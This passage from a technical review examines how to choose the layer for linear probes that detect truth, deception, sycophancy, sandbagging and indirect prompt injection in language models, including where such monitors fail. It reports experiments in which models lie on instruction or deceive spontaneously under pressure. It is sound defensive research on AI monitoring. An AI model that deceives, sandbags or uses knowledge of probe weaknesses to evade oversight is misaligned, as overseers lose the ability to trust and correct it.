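In early layers, where the model has not yet computed a reply, $q$ is close to 0 and the cosine is close to 1. The cosine falls to 0 when the two features are equally strong, and to −0.45 when the reply feature is about 1.6 times as strong as the truth feature. The measured direction rotates because the proportions of $t$ and $r$ in it change, while $t$ and $r$ themselves stay fixed.

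The existing data could help distinguish these accounts. Half the sum of the two measured directions gives the truth component, $p\,t$, and half the difference gives the reply component, $q\,r$. A researcher could compute both at every layer and check whether each keeps its direction. If both do, the model has kept its representation of truth and added one of the reply. If the truth component turns or disappears, the model has changed how it represents the statement.

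Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, compared honest and deceptive instructions in the same Llama model. They averaged the activations of sparse autoencoder features under each instruction and found the sharpest differences at around layers 10 to 15, which agrees well with the later study. Honest and neutral instructions gave similar averages. But the averages also change when the model only represents the instruction to deceive, so they do not show that the truth direction turned. Their probes could predict the model's "True" or "False" reply under every instruction, with accuracy peaking near layer 14. When the model complies, the reply is always either the truth or its opposite, so such a probe cannot distinguish the truth from the reply.

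### Attention heads that move the answer and the direction

Yang and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model responsible. They ran the model with an honest prompt but replaced the output of selected attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) with their average output under instructions to lie. Using 20 lying prompts with up to 100 examples each, they measured how much the model's preference for the correct answer changed and how far the truth direction turned toward the one in the lying run.

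Most heads had almost no effect on the answer when replaced alone. The few that mattered most were in layers 13 to 15. The researchers then replaced the most influential heads together, adding one at a time up to 30. As they added heads, the answer and the direction shifted together toward lying, and a handful of heads produced most of the effect on the answer. Replacing the same number of random heads had very little effect on the answer or the direction.

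Yang and colleagues conclude that the rotation and the lie probably have a common cause. The mixture account predicts the same result, since a head that helps write the false reply would change both the output and the measured direction. Testing whether the rotation itself causes the lie would require changing the direction while leaving these heads alone, for example by rotating the late truth direction back during a lying run and checking whether the model then answers honestly.

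### How context moves different concepts

Changing the instruction can rotate a mean-difference direction only if it affects the two classes differently, because anything it adds equally to every statement's activations cancels when one class mean is subtracted from the other.

Hu, Niu and Varma studied 23 base models in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (July 2026) and found that context moves different concepts in different ways. They put about 1,000 words into a neutral prompt and into prompts about, for example, a word's sensory properties or the feelings it evokes, and recorded how far and in which direction each word's vector moved. The most important direction explained only 7% to 15% of the variation in these movements. More concrete words moved in more consistent directions, and words with many close neighbors in meaning moved less.

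The pattern was partly shared between models. Hu and colleagues measured how similar words' movements were to one another in Qwen2.5-7B. They then used these similarities to predict how held-out words would move in three other models, given how the remaining words moved there. The predictions were clearly better than those made with shuffled similarities, so the movements are less likely to be an accident of one model's training. Like the lying study, this study compares contexts at the same depth (25%, 50% or 75%), so it does not show how a concept changes between layers. It also used single words rather than classes of statements, so it supports the general mechanism but not the particular reversal of truth.

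### How a small change travels through later layers

Fitted maps describe which activations tend to occur together. To learn what later layers do to a direction, a researcher can add a small vector and follow its effect. For a small change $\delta_\ell$ to the last token's activation, the change after the next layer is approximately

$$\delta_{\ell+1} \approx J_\ell(p)\,\delta_\ell,$$

where $J_\ell(p)$ is the layer's Jacobian for prompt $p$, a matrix that gives the effect of every small change in the layer's input on its output. Multiplying the Jacobians of successive layers predicts the whole path.

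Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, a paper from March 2026, shrank these matrices to 32 by 32. One of the 32 axes at each layer is the concept's mean-difference direction there, and the other 31 are chosen to capture where earlier changes along the concept direction end up. If $v_k$ is the concept direction at layer $k$ and $v_L$ the one at the end, the small model predicts the gain

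$$g_k \approx v_L \cdot J_{L-1} \cdots J_k\, v_k .$$

The gain is how much the final concept score changes per unit of $v_k$ added before layer $k$. It can be large even when $v_k$ and $v_L$ are perpendicular, if the layers in between turn the change toward $v_L$. A low cosine between two layers' directions therefore does not mean the early one has no influence on the late one.

Nettasinghe and Joseph tested the predictions on ten classification tasks, including sentiment, toxicity and irony, by adding the vectors to the full model on new prompts. The average rank correlation between the predicted and measured gains across layers was 0.77 in GPT-2, 0.81 in GPT-2-medium and 0.995 in GPT-2-large. They used 32 axes for every model, although the larger models have wider residual streams. They suggest that larger models may respond more regularly to small changes, but they did not test this explanation.

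The trend was observed in three models from one family, the largest with fewer than a billion parameters, and it did not hold for every task. Rank correlation also measures only whether the layers are in the right order, not the size of the effect. For tasks where the gain simply rises with depth, predicting a larger gain at each later layer would also give a high rank correlation, although the small model also reproduced some curves with more complicated shapes.

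The predictions apply to small changes at the last token of a particular prompt, so they do not imply that one linear map describes the model on all prompts. One map could not fit the lying experiment, where the early truth directions are almost the same under both instructions but the late ones are about 117 degrees apart on average. The map would carry the early direction to a single late direction, whose cosine with both measured directions could be at most about 0.53. To investigate the cause, a researcher could use the Jacobians to carry the early truth direction through the layers separately for honest and lying prompts. If the results diverged like the measured directions, the later layers would be turning the truth signal already present at that token. Otherwise, the difference would have to come from elsewhere, such as information that attention brings in from earlier tokens.

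## Choosing a layer for a probe

A researcher who only wants to detect a concept doesn't need to know why its direction changes between layers, because a new probe can find the concept at each layer. The most dependable way to choose a layer is to train a probe at every layer and compare the probes on validation data (labelled examples not used in training). A fixed default depth, or a rule based on when the direction stops rotating, would take less work, but the evidence for both is weak for safety concepts.

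### The sweep

1. Choose the metric and the token position to match how the probe will be used.
2. Divide the examples into training, validation and test sets, keeping related examples together.
3. Run the model once on every example and save the activations of all layers at the chosen position.
4. Train the same kind of probe at each layer, and compute any rescaling of the activations from the training set alone.
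5. Score every layer on the validation set and pick one by a rule written down in advance, including how to break ties.
6. Set the cut-off for raising an alarm on validation data too, then score the chosen probe once on the test set.
7. Report the validation scores of all layers along with the test score.

When there are few examples, cross-validation can replace the fixed validation set. The researcher divides everything except the test set into, say, five folds, trains on four and scores the fifth, repeats this so that each fold is scored once, and averages the scores. For a very deep model, the researcher can reasonably start with every third or fourth layer and then test the layers around the best ones.

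The training in step 4 can favor some layers by accident. Activations tend to grow with depth, so probes on later layers can produce the same scores with smaller weights, and a penalty on large weights affects them less. Garg and colleagues used the same penalty at every layer without rescaling the activations, which may have given later layers an advantage. Gao and colleagues avoided this by standardizing each layer's activations with statistics from the training set and tuning the penalty for each layer on validation data.

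### Metric and token position

AUROC is a good default metric, but it also rewards a probe for ranking harmless examples correctly among themselves. If a monitor may raise an alarm on at most 1% of harmless conversations, it is better to choose the layer by the share of harmful conversations the probe catches at that rate. Accuracy is acceptable when the classes are balanced.

The best layer can differ between token positions and kinds of probe, so the sweep should use the probe that will be deployed. Bajwa and Poesio chose each layer with a mean-difference probe on activations averaged over many tokens, then trained all five of their probes at that layer, including two that read only the last token. For sycophancy, the probes that averaged over tokens did worst on both test sets, so they had used a weak kind of probe to choose the layer for the stronger ones. They acknowledge that this choice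 slightly favors mean differences.

Markers in the prompt can also be good positions to probe. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI agent retrieves, such as an email. In the two models where they compared positions, the signal was strongest around the marker that opens the assistant's turn and weakened after the model had written its next tool call.

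Researchers can easily read the wrong token without noticing. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) probed 16 models for properties of words, such as their last letter. When a program processes several prompts at once, it pads the shorter ones to equal length. The early code assumed padding came at the end, but Gemma-2's came at the beginning, so the code read the wrong position. Gemma-2-9B seemed to identify a word's first letter only 9.8% of the time, but it was right every time when the researchers ran the prompts one by one and let the model answer freely. Printing the selected token for a few prompts catches this mistake.

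They also found that the last hidden state Hugging Face returns for such models has passed through the model's final normalization, while the earlier ones have not. A jump or dip at the end of the curve may therefore come partly from this normalization.

### Keeping related examples together

Splitting examples randomly into training and test sets can change which layer looks best and how well it scores. In an early version of their experiment, Acharya and colleagues had only about 100 different words, so the same word often appeared in both sets. A probe for a word's most frequent letter peaked at 1.000 at layer 2 of Qwen3-8B. When they kept all examples of a word in the same set, the score fell to 0.358, hardly better than the 0.309 from always guessing the most common answer. The probe had memorized words, which is easy in early layers because the activation still largely reflects the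 token.

The low score was also misleading, because the probe had so few words to learn from. With a vocabulary of 6,000 words and the same kind of grouped split, it reached 0.845, compared with 0.256 for guessing. The experiments also differed in the number of examples and the layers they covered, so vocabulary size may not account for all of the improvement.

Matched pairs can cause the opposite error. If the honest version of a sentence is in the training set and the deceptive version in the validation set, a probe that has memorized the sentence will tend to give the deceptive version the wrong label. Bajwa and Poesio therefore kept both members of a pair in the same fold. Before splitting their main dataset, Garg and colleagues removed duplicates and kept only one response per prompt.

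The groups should be larger for a monitor that will face new situations. Dong and colleagues grouped their data by setting, a combination of an agent's instructions, a set of tasks and a type of attack. They trained on 8 of 92 settings, and their strictest test used 16 others that shared none of these three elements with the training data.

### Selection rules in two safety studies

In an October 2026 paper, Bajwa and Poesio computed a five-fold cross-validated AUROC for each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B and chose the earliest layer with the highest score. For deception, layers 12 and 13 both scored 1.000, so they used layer 12. The best scores were lower for high-stakes situations (0.949 at layer 20) and sycophancy (0.940 at layer 19). They chose all three layers using training data, so the choice could not inflate their test scores.

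Garg and colleagues chose the layer with the highest five-fold cross-validation accuracy and also gave ties to the earlier layer. They excluded the last four layers because another part of their system has to predict the activation four layers after the one it reads. Using responses from the WildGuard safety dataset, they chose layer 20 in Qwen3-8B, layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 34 in InternLM3-8B, with accuracies of 83% to 86%. On a second dataset, S-Eval, accuracy at these layers was 84% to 91%.

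Garg and colleagues also repeated the sweep for Qwen and Llama with longer responses and three random seeds. In each case, the chosen layer's average accuracy was within 0.25 percentage points of the best. That gap is too small to justify switching layers, since accuracy varied by 0.6 to 1.0 points between folds in the original sweep. The repeated sweep suggests that the chosen layers are good but doesn't show that they are the best.

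The full curve of probe accuracy across layers matters because two distant layers can score well for different reasons. When Acharya and colleagues asked models for a word's last letter, probe accuracy at the answer position had an early bump at about 10% of the depth, and the bump was of similar height in every model. Accuracy rose again after the halfway point, much more so in larger models. They think the early bump may come from attention copying the word's spelling to the neighboring token. In small models, the highest score could fall in the first few layers, so looking only at each model's best layer would compare the early signal in some models with the late signal in others.

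The same plot should include a baseline that uses only the text, because otherwise a sweep might find the layer where a surface property such as word length is easiest to read. In one of the paper's counting tasks, word length alone predicted the answer 43.9% of the time, compared with 31.1% for guessing. The probe beat the best predictor based on such surface properties in only 2 of the 16 models.

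### Selection optimism

The best of many layers usually looks better than it is, because a layer is more likely to come first when its validation error happens to be in its favor. Suppose that 32 layers all have a true AUROC of 0.90, and that each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02. A validation set with about 130 examples per class gives errors of roughly this size. The largest of 32 such errors averages 2.07 standard deviations, so the best layer will appear to have an AUROC of about

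$$0.90 + 2.07 \times 0.02 \approx 0.94.$$

The number of layers makes little difference. With 80 layers, the apparent AUROC would be about 0.95. Adding validation data helps more. Four times as many examples would halve the error and lower the apparent AUROC to 0.92.

Real errors are not independent, because every layer is scored on the same examples and an unusual example tends to mislead neighboring layers in the same way. If the errors of any two layers have a correlation of $\rho$, part of the error raises or lowers all the scores together and cannot affect which layer comes first. The average optimism for $\sigma = 0.02$ is then

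$$2.07\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}.$$

With a correlation of 0.9, the optimism is 0.013, so the best layer appears to have an AUROC of 0.913 instead of 0.94. The optimism is even smaller when one layer really is much better than the rest, because chance then rarely affects which layer is chosen.

Acharya and colleagues measured how much choosing the best layer inflates a probe's accuracy, using 12 layers in each of their 16 models. They divided the examples into three folds. For each fold, they chose the layer that did best on the other two and recorded its accuracy on the remaining one. Taking the highest point of the accuracy curve instead gave a result 0.001 to 0.019 higher, depending on the task. If errors at the 12 layers were independent, this method would overstate accuracy by about 0.023 for a probe with 80% accuracy on 800 examples. These are accuracies rather than AUROCs, but they suggest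 that the correction is usually modest.

Their method does not remove all the optimism. If the folds are A, B and C, the layer for fold A depends on scores from B and C, but the probe scored on B was trained on A and C. Examples from A therefore influenced the choice somewhat. A fully nested procedure would set A aside, choose the layer by cross-validation within B and C, and then score that layer on A. A single untouched test set also prevents this influence, with less computation.

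A bias of 0.01 or 0.02 matters when a comparison is close. A probe chosen from 32 layers has an unfair advantage over a text classifier that has only one version. Gao and colleagues reported the best layer by test accuracy for every method they compared. Each method had the same number of layers to choose from, so the ranking of methods is fairly reliable, but the accuracies themselves are probably slightly too high, including the 88.3% for their probe in Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over six datasets. The average over all layers was 83.7%, and this gap is mostly a real effect of depth, since choosing the best layer by test accuracy would not normally inflate the result that much.

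Dong and colleagues also picked the layer they reported by its AUROC on the strictest test set, because they wanted to describe the strongest signal in each model. The AUROCs ranged from 0.934 to 0.979 across eight models. For GLM-5.2, the 22,691 scored points in the test set came from only 16 settings, and points from the same setting share much of their error. To estimate the uncertainty, a researcher should therefore resample whole settings rather than single points.

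Every other choice made by score inflates the best result further. Trying three token positions and two kinds of probe at 32 layers gives 192 candidates, and if their errors were independent, the best would appear to reach about 0.95 in the earlier example. Control experiments need to try the same number of candidates. With 130 examples per class and shuffled labels, the best of 32 independent layers would have an AUROC of about 0.57 on average, so 0.5 is too low a baseline for the best real layer.

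A change in the kind of data can matter far more than how carefully the layer is selected. When Bajwa and Poesio moved from their own high-stakes examples to real conversations, the AUROC of every probe fell by 0.20 to 0.28, at least ten times the largest optimism in the character study. Careful selection gives a fair estimate of performance on new data of the same kind, but it cannot predict how far performance will fall on a different kind.

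### Fixed-depth defaults

A good default depth would make the layer sweep unnecessary. Odonnat and colleagues provide the strongest case for one. In November 2026, they ran more than 54,000 evaluations of nine language models on 24 text-classification tasks. They recorded activations at eight points in each block, including the residual stream after the block and the output of each normalization step, and averaged them over the text's tokens.

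By default, they recommend probing the output of the second normalization at 60% of the depth, which is the rescaled copy of the residual stream that the MLP takes as input. In a 32-layer model, their formula selects the nineteenth block. Probes there were on average 2.44 percentage points more accurate than probes on the residual stream after the last layer, which is 86.0% of the gain from using the best combination of layer and recording point for each model. Choosing the best layer of the residual stream recovered only 39.3% of that gain, even though it required a sweep over layers.

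The recording point contributed more than the depth did. Using the residual stream at 60% depth raised accuracy by only about half a point on average, and in one model lowered it by 1.1 points. The normalized vector contains nothing about a token that the stream lacks at that point, so the gain must come from the information being easier for a linear classifier to use. One possible reason is that normalization gives the tokens' vectors similar lengths, which keeps a few very long ones from dominating a plain average. If so, a probe that reads a single token may benefit less. Including this recording point in a sweep takes little extra work.

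The 86.0% is an unreliable estimate for a new model. Odonnat and colleagues chose both the depth and the recording point after seeing the results for these nine models, which probably makes the default look better than it would elsewhere. But they also used test scores to find the best combination, which inflates the maximum gain and so lowers the percentage. Even among these models, the best depth was about 70% in the Qwen3 family and about 50% in Llama 3 and Gemma 3. The default did not beat the last layer in 22.2% of the 216 pairs of model and task.

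These were ordinary text-classification tasks in 31 languages, not safety concepts. The layers researchers have chosen for safety probes are much more spread out. The table combines results from Dong and colleagues, Garg and colleagues, and Bajwa and Poesio. Bajwa and Poesio also report the layers chosen in two earlier studies that used 70-billion-parameter models.

| Concept | Model | Chosen layer | Relative depth |
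|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Qwen3.5-9B | 2 of 32 | 6% |
| Prompt injection | Qwen3.5-27B | 18 of 64 | 28% |
| Prompt injection | Qwen3.5-2B | 7 of 24 | 29% |
| Prompt injection | GLM-5.2 | 38 of 78 | 49% |
| Deception | Llama-3.3-70B | 22 of 80 | 28% |
| Deception | Llama-3.1-8B | 12 of 32 | 38% |
| High-stakes situations | a 70B model | 31 of 80 | 39% |
| High-stakes situations | Llama-3.1-8B | 20 of 32 | 63% |
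| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 19 of 32 | 59% |
| Harmful responses | Llama-3.1-8B | 14 of 32 | 44% |

The prompt-injection results are the most useful comparison, because the concept, the training method and the kind of token position were the same in every model. Even within the Qwen3.5 family, the peak ranged from 6% to 29% of the depth. In the other four models that Dong and colleagues tested, the peak came later than in GLM-5.2. The two studies that probed for high-stakes situations used the same source of training data but different models, kinds of probe and selection metrics, any of which could explain the gap between 39% and 63%.

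Dong and colleagues found that strong signals usually extended over several neighboring layers, so a probe at the default 60% depth may perform nearly as well as one at the peak. In Qwen3-8B, they used layer 25 for a probe trained on English data and layer 34 for one trained on both English and Chinese. Their AUROCs on the English test were 0.975 and 0.972, respectively, so the nine-layer difference had little effect on the score.

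A default of about 60% depth is therefore a sensible starting point when there are too few labelled examples to compare layers. When there are enough, a sweep is better, and Dong and colleagues recommend running one for each model on a small calibration set. Their probe for Qwen3-8B reached an AUROC of 0.909 on the strictest test with only 256 training examples, which suggests that a sweep can be useful without much data.

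### Waiting until the direction settles

Henry proposes choosing the layer based on the direction's behavior instead of the probe's score. In Henry's data, directions rotate a great deal within each region around a peak in separation, so a probe fitted at the peak may capture a direction that is still changing. Henry therefore suggests taking the direction from the last layer of the region and applying it at the next layer, called the handoff layer. Although rotation motivates this rule, the handoff layer is determined by the low points of the separation curve, not by measuring rotation.

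To test the rule, Henry removed concept directions by directional ablation and measured how much separation between the classes remained at the model's last layer. One run ablated the direction at each region's handoff layer, and the other at each region's separation peak. Ablation at the handoff layers removed more separation in 341 of the 493 combinations of concept and model (69.2%).

But the handoff layer can never come before the peak, and this alone could explain the result, because an ablation closer to the last layer leaves fewer layers that could write the concept back before the measurement. To separate the effect of settling from the effect of depth, Henry compared the handoff layers with other layers at a similar depth.

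| Comparison layers | Layers ablated for comparison | Cases where the handoff layers removed more separation |
|---|---|---|
| Separation peaks | one per region | 341 of 493 (69.2%) |
| A layer near the depth of the first handoff | one in total | 361 of 382 (94.5%) |
| Layers near the depth of each handoff | one per region | 263 of 493 (53.3%) |

When Henry matched the layers in this control by both number and depth, the advantage of the handoff layers almost disappeared. The remaining 53.3% is not significantly better than chance (p = 0.456 in a test across models). If settling itself were useful, the handoff layers should have done better than other layers just as deep. The first version of the control had seemed to support the rule overwhelmingly, but it compared ablation at an average of 2.57 handoff layers with ablation at a single layer, usually one much shallower than most of the handoff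 layers. Henry withdrew the earlier claim and now attributes most of the advantage over the separation peak to depth.

The corrected control is imperfect because every concept's last region ends at the model's last layer, which leaves no later layer to compare it with. In 453 of the 493 cases, Henry had to take at least one comparison layer from inside a region. In the other 40, the handoff layers removed more separation only 16 times, which doesn't favor the rule either, but 17 of those 40 cases come from one model with a fault in its stored data. A small benefit from settling is still possible.

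None of these comparisons measured how accurately a probe detects the concept in new text. Ablation results can differ from probe accuracy because a probe may still detect the concept after one direction is removed. Henry reports that ablating the mean-difference direction in GPT-2 cut a probe's score on held-out examples from 0.995 to 0.64, while in Gemma-2-2b the score stayed at about 0.95. Ablation may also look most effective near the end of the network even if probes work better in earlier layers.

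The settling rule also gives one handoff layer per region, and most concepts have more than one region, so a researcher who needs a single layer to read from would still have to choose among them. A better test would choose one layer by this rule and another by validation AUROC, then compare probes from both layers on the same new data. Until someone does this, there is no good reason to prefer the rule to a sweep.

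### When many layers tie

Ties between layers are common. In Bajwa and Poesio's deception data, all ten layers from 11 to 20 had an AUROC of at least 0.996. Ties can be identified by comparing layers on the same examples and estimating the uncertainty of the difference in AUROC, for instance by resampling whole groups of related examples. If each AUROC has a standard error of 0.02 and the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the difference has a standard error of about 0.009. A simple convention is to treat a layer as tied with the best if their AUROCs differ by no more than one standard error of the difference.

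When many layers score close to 1, the validation data is probably too easy to reveal differences between them. The deception probes are evidence for this, because the best of the five reached an AUROC of only 0.706 on a harder test, in which role-play characters had a reason to lie. Adding part of a harder dataset to the validation data might separate the tied layers, as long as none of that part is in the final test. Examples with a different format or wording are especially useful, such as negated statements for a truth probe.

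If layers are still tied, the choice can depend on how the probe will be used. An early layer leaves more layers after it in which to act on an alarm, and if a separate copy of the model does the monitoring, that copy can stop computing there. But the earliest tied layer is at the edge of the range, so a small change in the data or an off-by-one error in the layer number could leave the probe at a layer where it works less well.

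A layer in the middle of the tied range is therefore the safer default when there is no practical reason to use an earlier one. For the deception data, that would be layer 15 or 16 instead of 12. It also helps to train probes at both ends of the range and score them on the final test data, without using those scores to change the choice of layer. If the scores differ substantially, the layers were tied only on the validation data, and the report should give the whole range of scores.

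## How the layer changes what a truth or safety probe seems to show

Probes at two layers can score equally well on validation data and still support opposite conclusions about what a model represents. Equal scores only show that both probes separate the kind of examples the researcher collected. On other kinds of examples, one probe may keep working while the other gets the ranking almost entirely backwards.

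### City facts and their negations

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", using the activation at the final period. From layer 4 onward, the probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly on new statements of the same form. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they scored false statements above true ones almost every time. The probes from the middle layers worked on negated statements too.

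An AUROC near 0 is more informative than one near 0.5 because it means the probe detects a strong signal whose relation to truth has reversed. That signal may be whether the named city is in the named country.

| Statement | City and country match | True |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Australia | no | no |
| Paris is not in France | yes | no |
| Paris is not in Australia | no | yes |

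A probe that detects matches gets every affirmative statement right and every negated one wrong. To represent truth, the model also has to take the word "not" into account, which it might only start doing in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues describe the early probes as capturing the sentence's polarity (whether it is affirmative or negated), but polarity alone cannot be the signal because all the training statements were affirmative. A sweep over layers that used only affirmative statements would not reveal the errors on negated ones, and a rule that breaks ties in favor of the earliest layer could easily select one of the inverted probes.

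### The polarity-dependent and general truth directions

In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, explained such failures by proposing two truth directions. The general direction $t_G$ separates true from false statements regardless of polarity. The polarity-dependent direction $t_P$ separates affirmative statements one way and negated statements the opposite way. Let $\tau$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Leaving out everything unrelated to truth, the activation is

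$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P .$$

In the city data, $\tau p$ is 1 when the city and country match and −1 when they do not, so $t_P$ is a direction for whether they match.

The mean difference between true and false statements is $2(t_G + t_P)$ for affirmative statements and $2(t_G - t_P)$ for negated ones. If $t_G$ and $t_P$ are perpendicular, with lengths $g$ and $q$, the cosine between these two mean differences is

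$$\frac{g^2 - q^2}{g^2 + q^2},$$

the same formula as for a truth feature mixed with a reply feature. A mean-difference probe fitted to affirmative statements therefore inverts on negated ones whenever $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$.

Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explained. At layer 7, the shares were about 0.38 for $t_P$ and 0.1 for $t_G$. If the shares are proportional to $q^2$ and $g^2$, the cosine there is about −0.58, which fits the inverted scores. At layer 12, both shares were about 0.33, which gives a cosine of 0. By layer 16, $t_G$ explained more of the variance than $t_P$, whose share was falling.

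Bürger and colleagues analyzed only layer 12 and concluded that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace. Poulis and colleagues argue that this subspace reflects a transition in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions, and their measurements on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct support this. An analysis of layer 7 alone would have found mostly the match between city and country, and an analysis of a later layer would have found mostly general truth. The two-dimensional account still describes layer 12 well.

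The probes for simple facts also changed direction sharply in the middle layers. Late probes pointed in more similar directions than early ones did, much like the preference directions in Gemma-3-27B. Part of this change is probably due to the same label corresponding to a more refined concept in later layers, since the early probes detect a match and the later ones detect truth.

### Arithmetic and counting

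The right layer also depends on what the model has to work out. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on correct and incorrect sums, and on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", with five cities listed. These probes peaked at much later layers than probes for simple facts. At layer 12, a probe for sums with one operation had an AUROC of only about 0.65 on its own task. Someone who chose layer 12 because probes for city facts were nearly perfect there might conclude that the model barely represents whether a sum is correct. At layer 25, correct and incorrect one-step sums were clearly separated, and the probe trained on them also had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple city facts, negated facts and pairs of facts.

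Even at a later layer, probes did worse on longer lists. At layer 25, a probe trained on lists of five cities had an AUROC of 0.82 on new lists of five. Performance was near perfect for lists of two and began to drop at lists of three. Lists of two were easy, perhaps because the model only has to check whether both cities are in the named country, which requires no real counting. A probe trained on lists of two had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five. Harder statements were also longer, so length may explain some of the difference. The four models in the study had at most 9 billion parameters.

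The wording around a statement also affects the directions. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it, the directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those for the bare statement at the same layer. Without the "Answer" cue, the directions stayed closely aligned with the original ones. A layer chosen using bare statements should therefore be retested in the format used in deployment.

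### Deception results by layer

Deception probes can also score equally well on familiar data but differently on new data. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares two settings in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. In the instructed setting, the system prompt told the model to deceive or to be honest. In the spontaneous setting, it gave the model only a reason to deceive, such as a heavy fine if it reported a factory accident. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on honest replies and the accuracy on deceptive replies, so guessing gives 0.5.

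| Training setting → test setting | Layer 20 | Layer 25 | Layer 30 | Layer 35 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous → spontaneous | 0.918 | 0.914 | 0.922 | 0.929 | 0.922 |
| Spontaneous → instructed | 0.870 | 0.820 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.970 |
| Instructed → instructed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Instructed → spontaneous | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.638 | 0.873 | 0.851 |

The first two rows are the most comparable because both use probes trained on the tokens of the reply. Layers 25 and 30 differed by less than 0.01 on spontaneous deception but by 0.16 on instructed deception. The last row shows a larger change, but those probes were trained at the last token of the prompt and applied to the reply, so the perfect scores in the row above come from different probes. A balanced accuracy of exactly 0.5 can also mean that a probe put every reply in the same class. Such a probe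 might still rank replies correctly and only need a new cut-off. These figures come from one random seed, but when Luikham repeated the experiment at layer 35 with two more seeds, the results changed by at most about 0.04.

### When the training data matters more than the layer

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma-2-9B and found that the layer mattered much less than the training prompts. Each probe learned to tell whether the model had been instructed to be honest or deceptive as it repeated a simple fact. They varied the wording of the two system prompts, the set of facts, the tokens used and the layer. The system prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' AUROC on three deception datasets, while the layer explained 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. In Llama-3.3-70B, the system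 prompts explained 71.0% and the layer 5.8%.

The layer's low share of the variance applies only to the layers compared. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, the experiment used layers 20, 25 and 31, leaving out the early layers, where the truth probes were inverted. Suppose AUROC varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.10, and three layers average 0.70, 0.72 and 0.74. If the two effects are additive, the layer explains 2.6% of the variance. Including a fourth layer with an average of 0.40 would raise this to 66%. The study is good evidence that improving the training contrast helps more than refining the layer once a researcher has restricted the choice to plausible layers, but it does not show that any layer will work.

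The prompt could have a large effect even at a fixed layer. At layer 20, on one set of lies told under pressure, the standard honest-or-deceptive prompts gave an AUROC of 0.374, and prompts about dishonesty under pressure gave 0.697. Natarajan and colleagues chose the better prompts after seeing the results, so 0.697 is a somewhat optimistic estimate.

Changing the layer may not help if a probe has learned the wrong property. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested existing lie and truth probes on models that played characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. Most probes did well when true replies came from the ordinary assistant and false ones from the character, but they could have been detecting the system prompt. When both kinds of reply followed the same character prompt, the AUROC of one probe in Llama-3.3-70B fell from 0.901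 to 0.328.

In another test, the model had to put its answer in square brackets. The wrong answer followed this instruction, while the correct answer was in round brackets. All but one of the earlier probes had an AUROC below 0.4 on this test, which suggests that they partly detected whether a reply followed instructions. The exception scored 0.956, but it was inverted on some of the other tests.

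For two of the probes, the earliest layers with the highest validation score were layers 4 and 5 out of 80. Von Klinski and colleagues instead used a separate set of deceptive role-plays to choose layers 22 and 36. The probe at layer 22 still had an AUROC of only 0.438 when honest and deceptive replies followed the same character prompt. A new probe, whose training data included questions with system prompts instructing the model to answer incorrectly, reached 0.976. Validating on the role-plays had ruled out an implausible layer, but the probe needed different training data to distinguish truth from obedience to the prompt.

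### Claims about what a model knows

A probe's score is not enough to show that a model "knows" a statement is false, though it is sometimes used that way. For example, at layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on affirmative city facts would give the true statement "Paris is not in Australia" a low truth score. Probes at late layers may instead follow the reply the model is about to give. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment with fine-tuned models that answered truthfully in some contexts and untruthfully in others. In the untruthful contexts, probes in the middle layers usually still gave the correct answer, but those in later layers sometimes followed the model's output. This is consistent with truth directions reversing in late layers when a model is told to lie. To support a claim about what a model knows, the test data must therefore include cases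 where the truth differs both from surface associations and from the model's reply.

Showing that a model has no representation of something is even harder, because a probe may have failed only because the researcher tried the wrong layer, token or training data. At the same layer, Luikham's probes for spontaneous deception had a balanced accuracy of only 0.530 on the last token of the prompt but 0.934 on the tokens of the reply.

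In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) also kept the layer fixed, at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it on three other datasets. On sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, the probe's AUROC was 0.606. A probe trained on sandbagging reached 0.869, even though it could use only the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most. The information was therefore present at that layer, but the first probe had learned a direction that did not carry over to sandbagging.

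Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion for truth in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on one type of truth, such as empirical or logical truth, worked on other types but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. A single probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them. A failed transfer is therefore weak evidence that no general direction exists. A negative result can support the narrower claim that this kind of probe, trained on this data, did not detect the concept at the layers and tokens tested.

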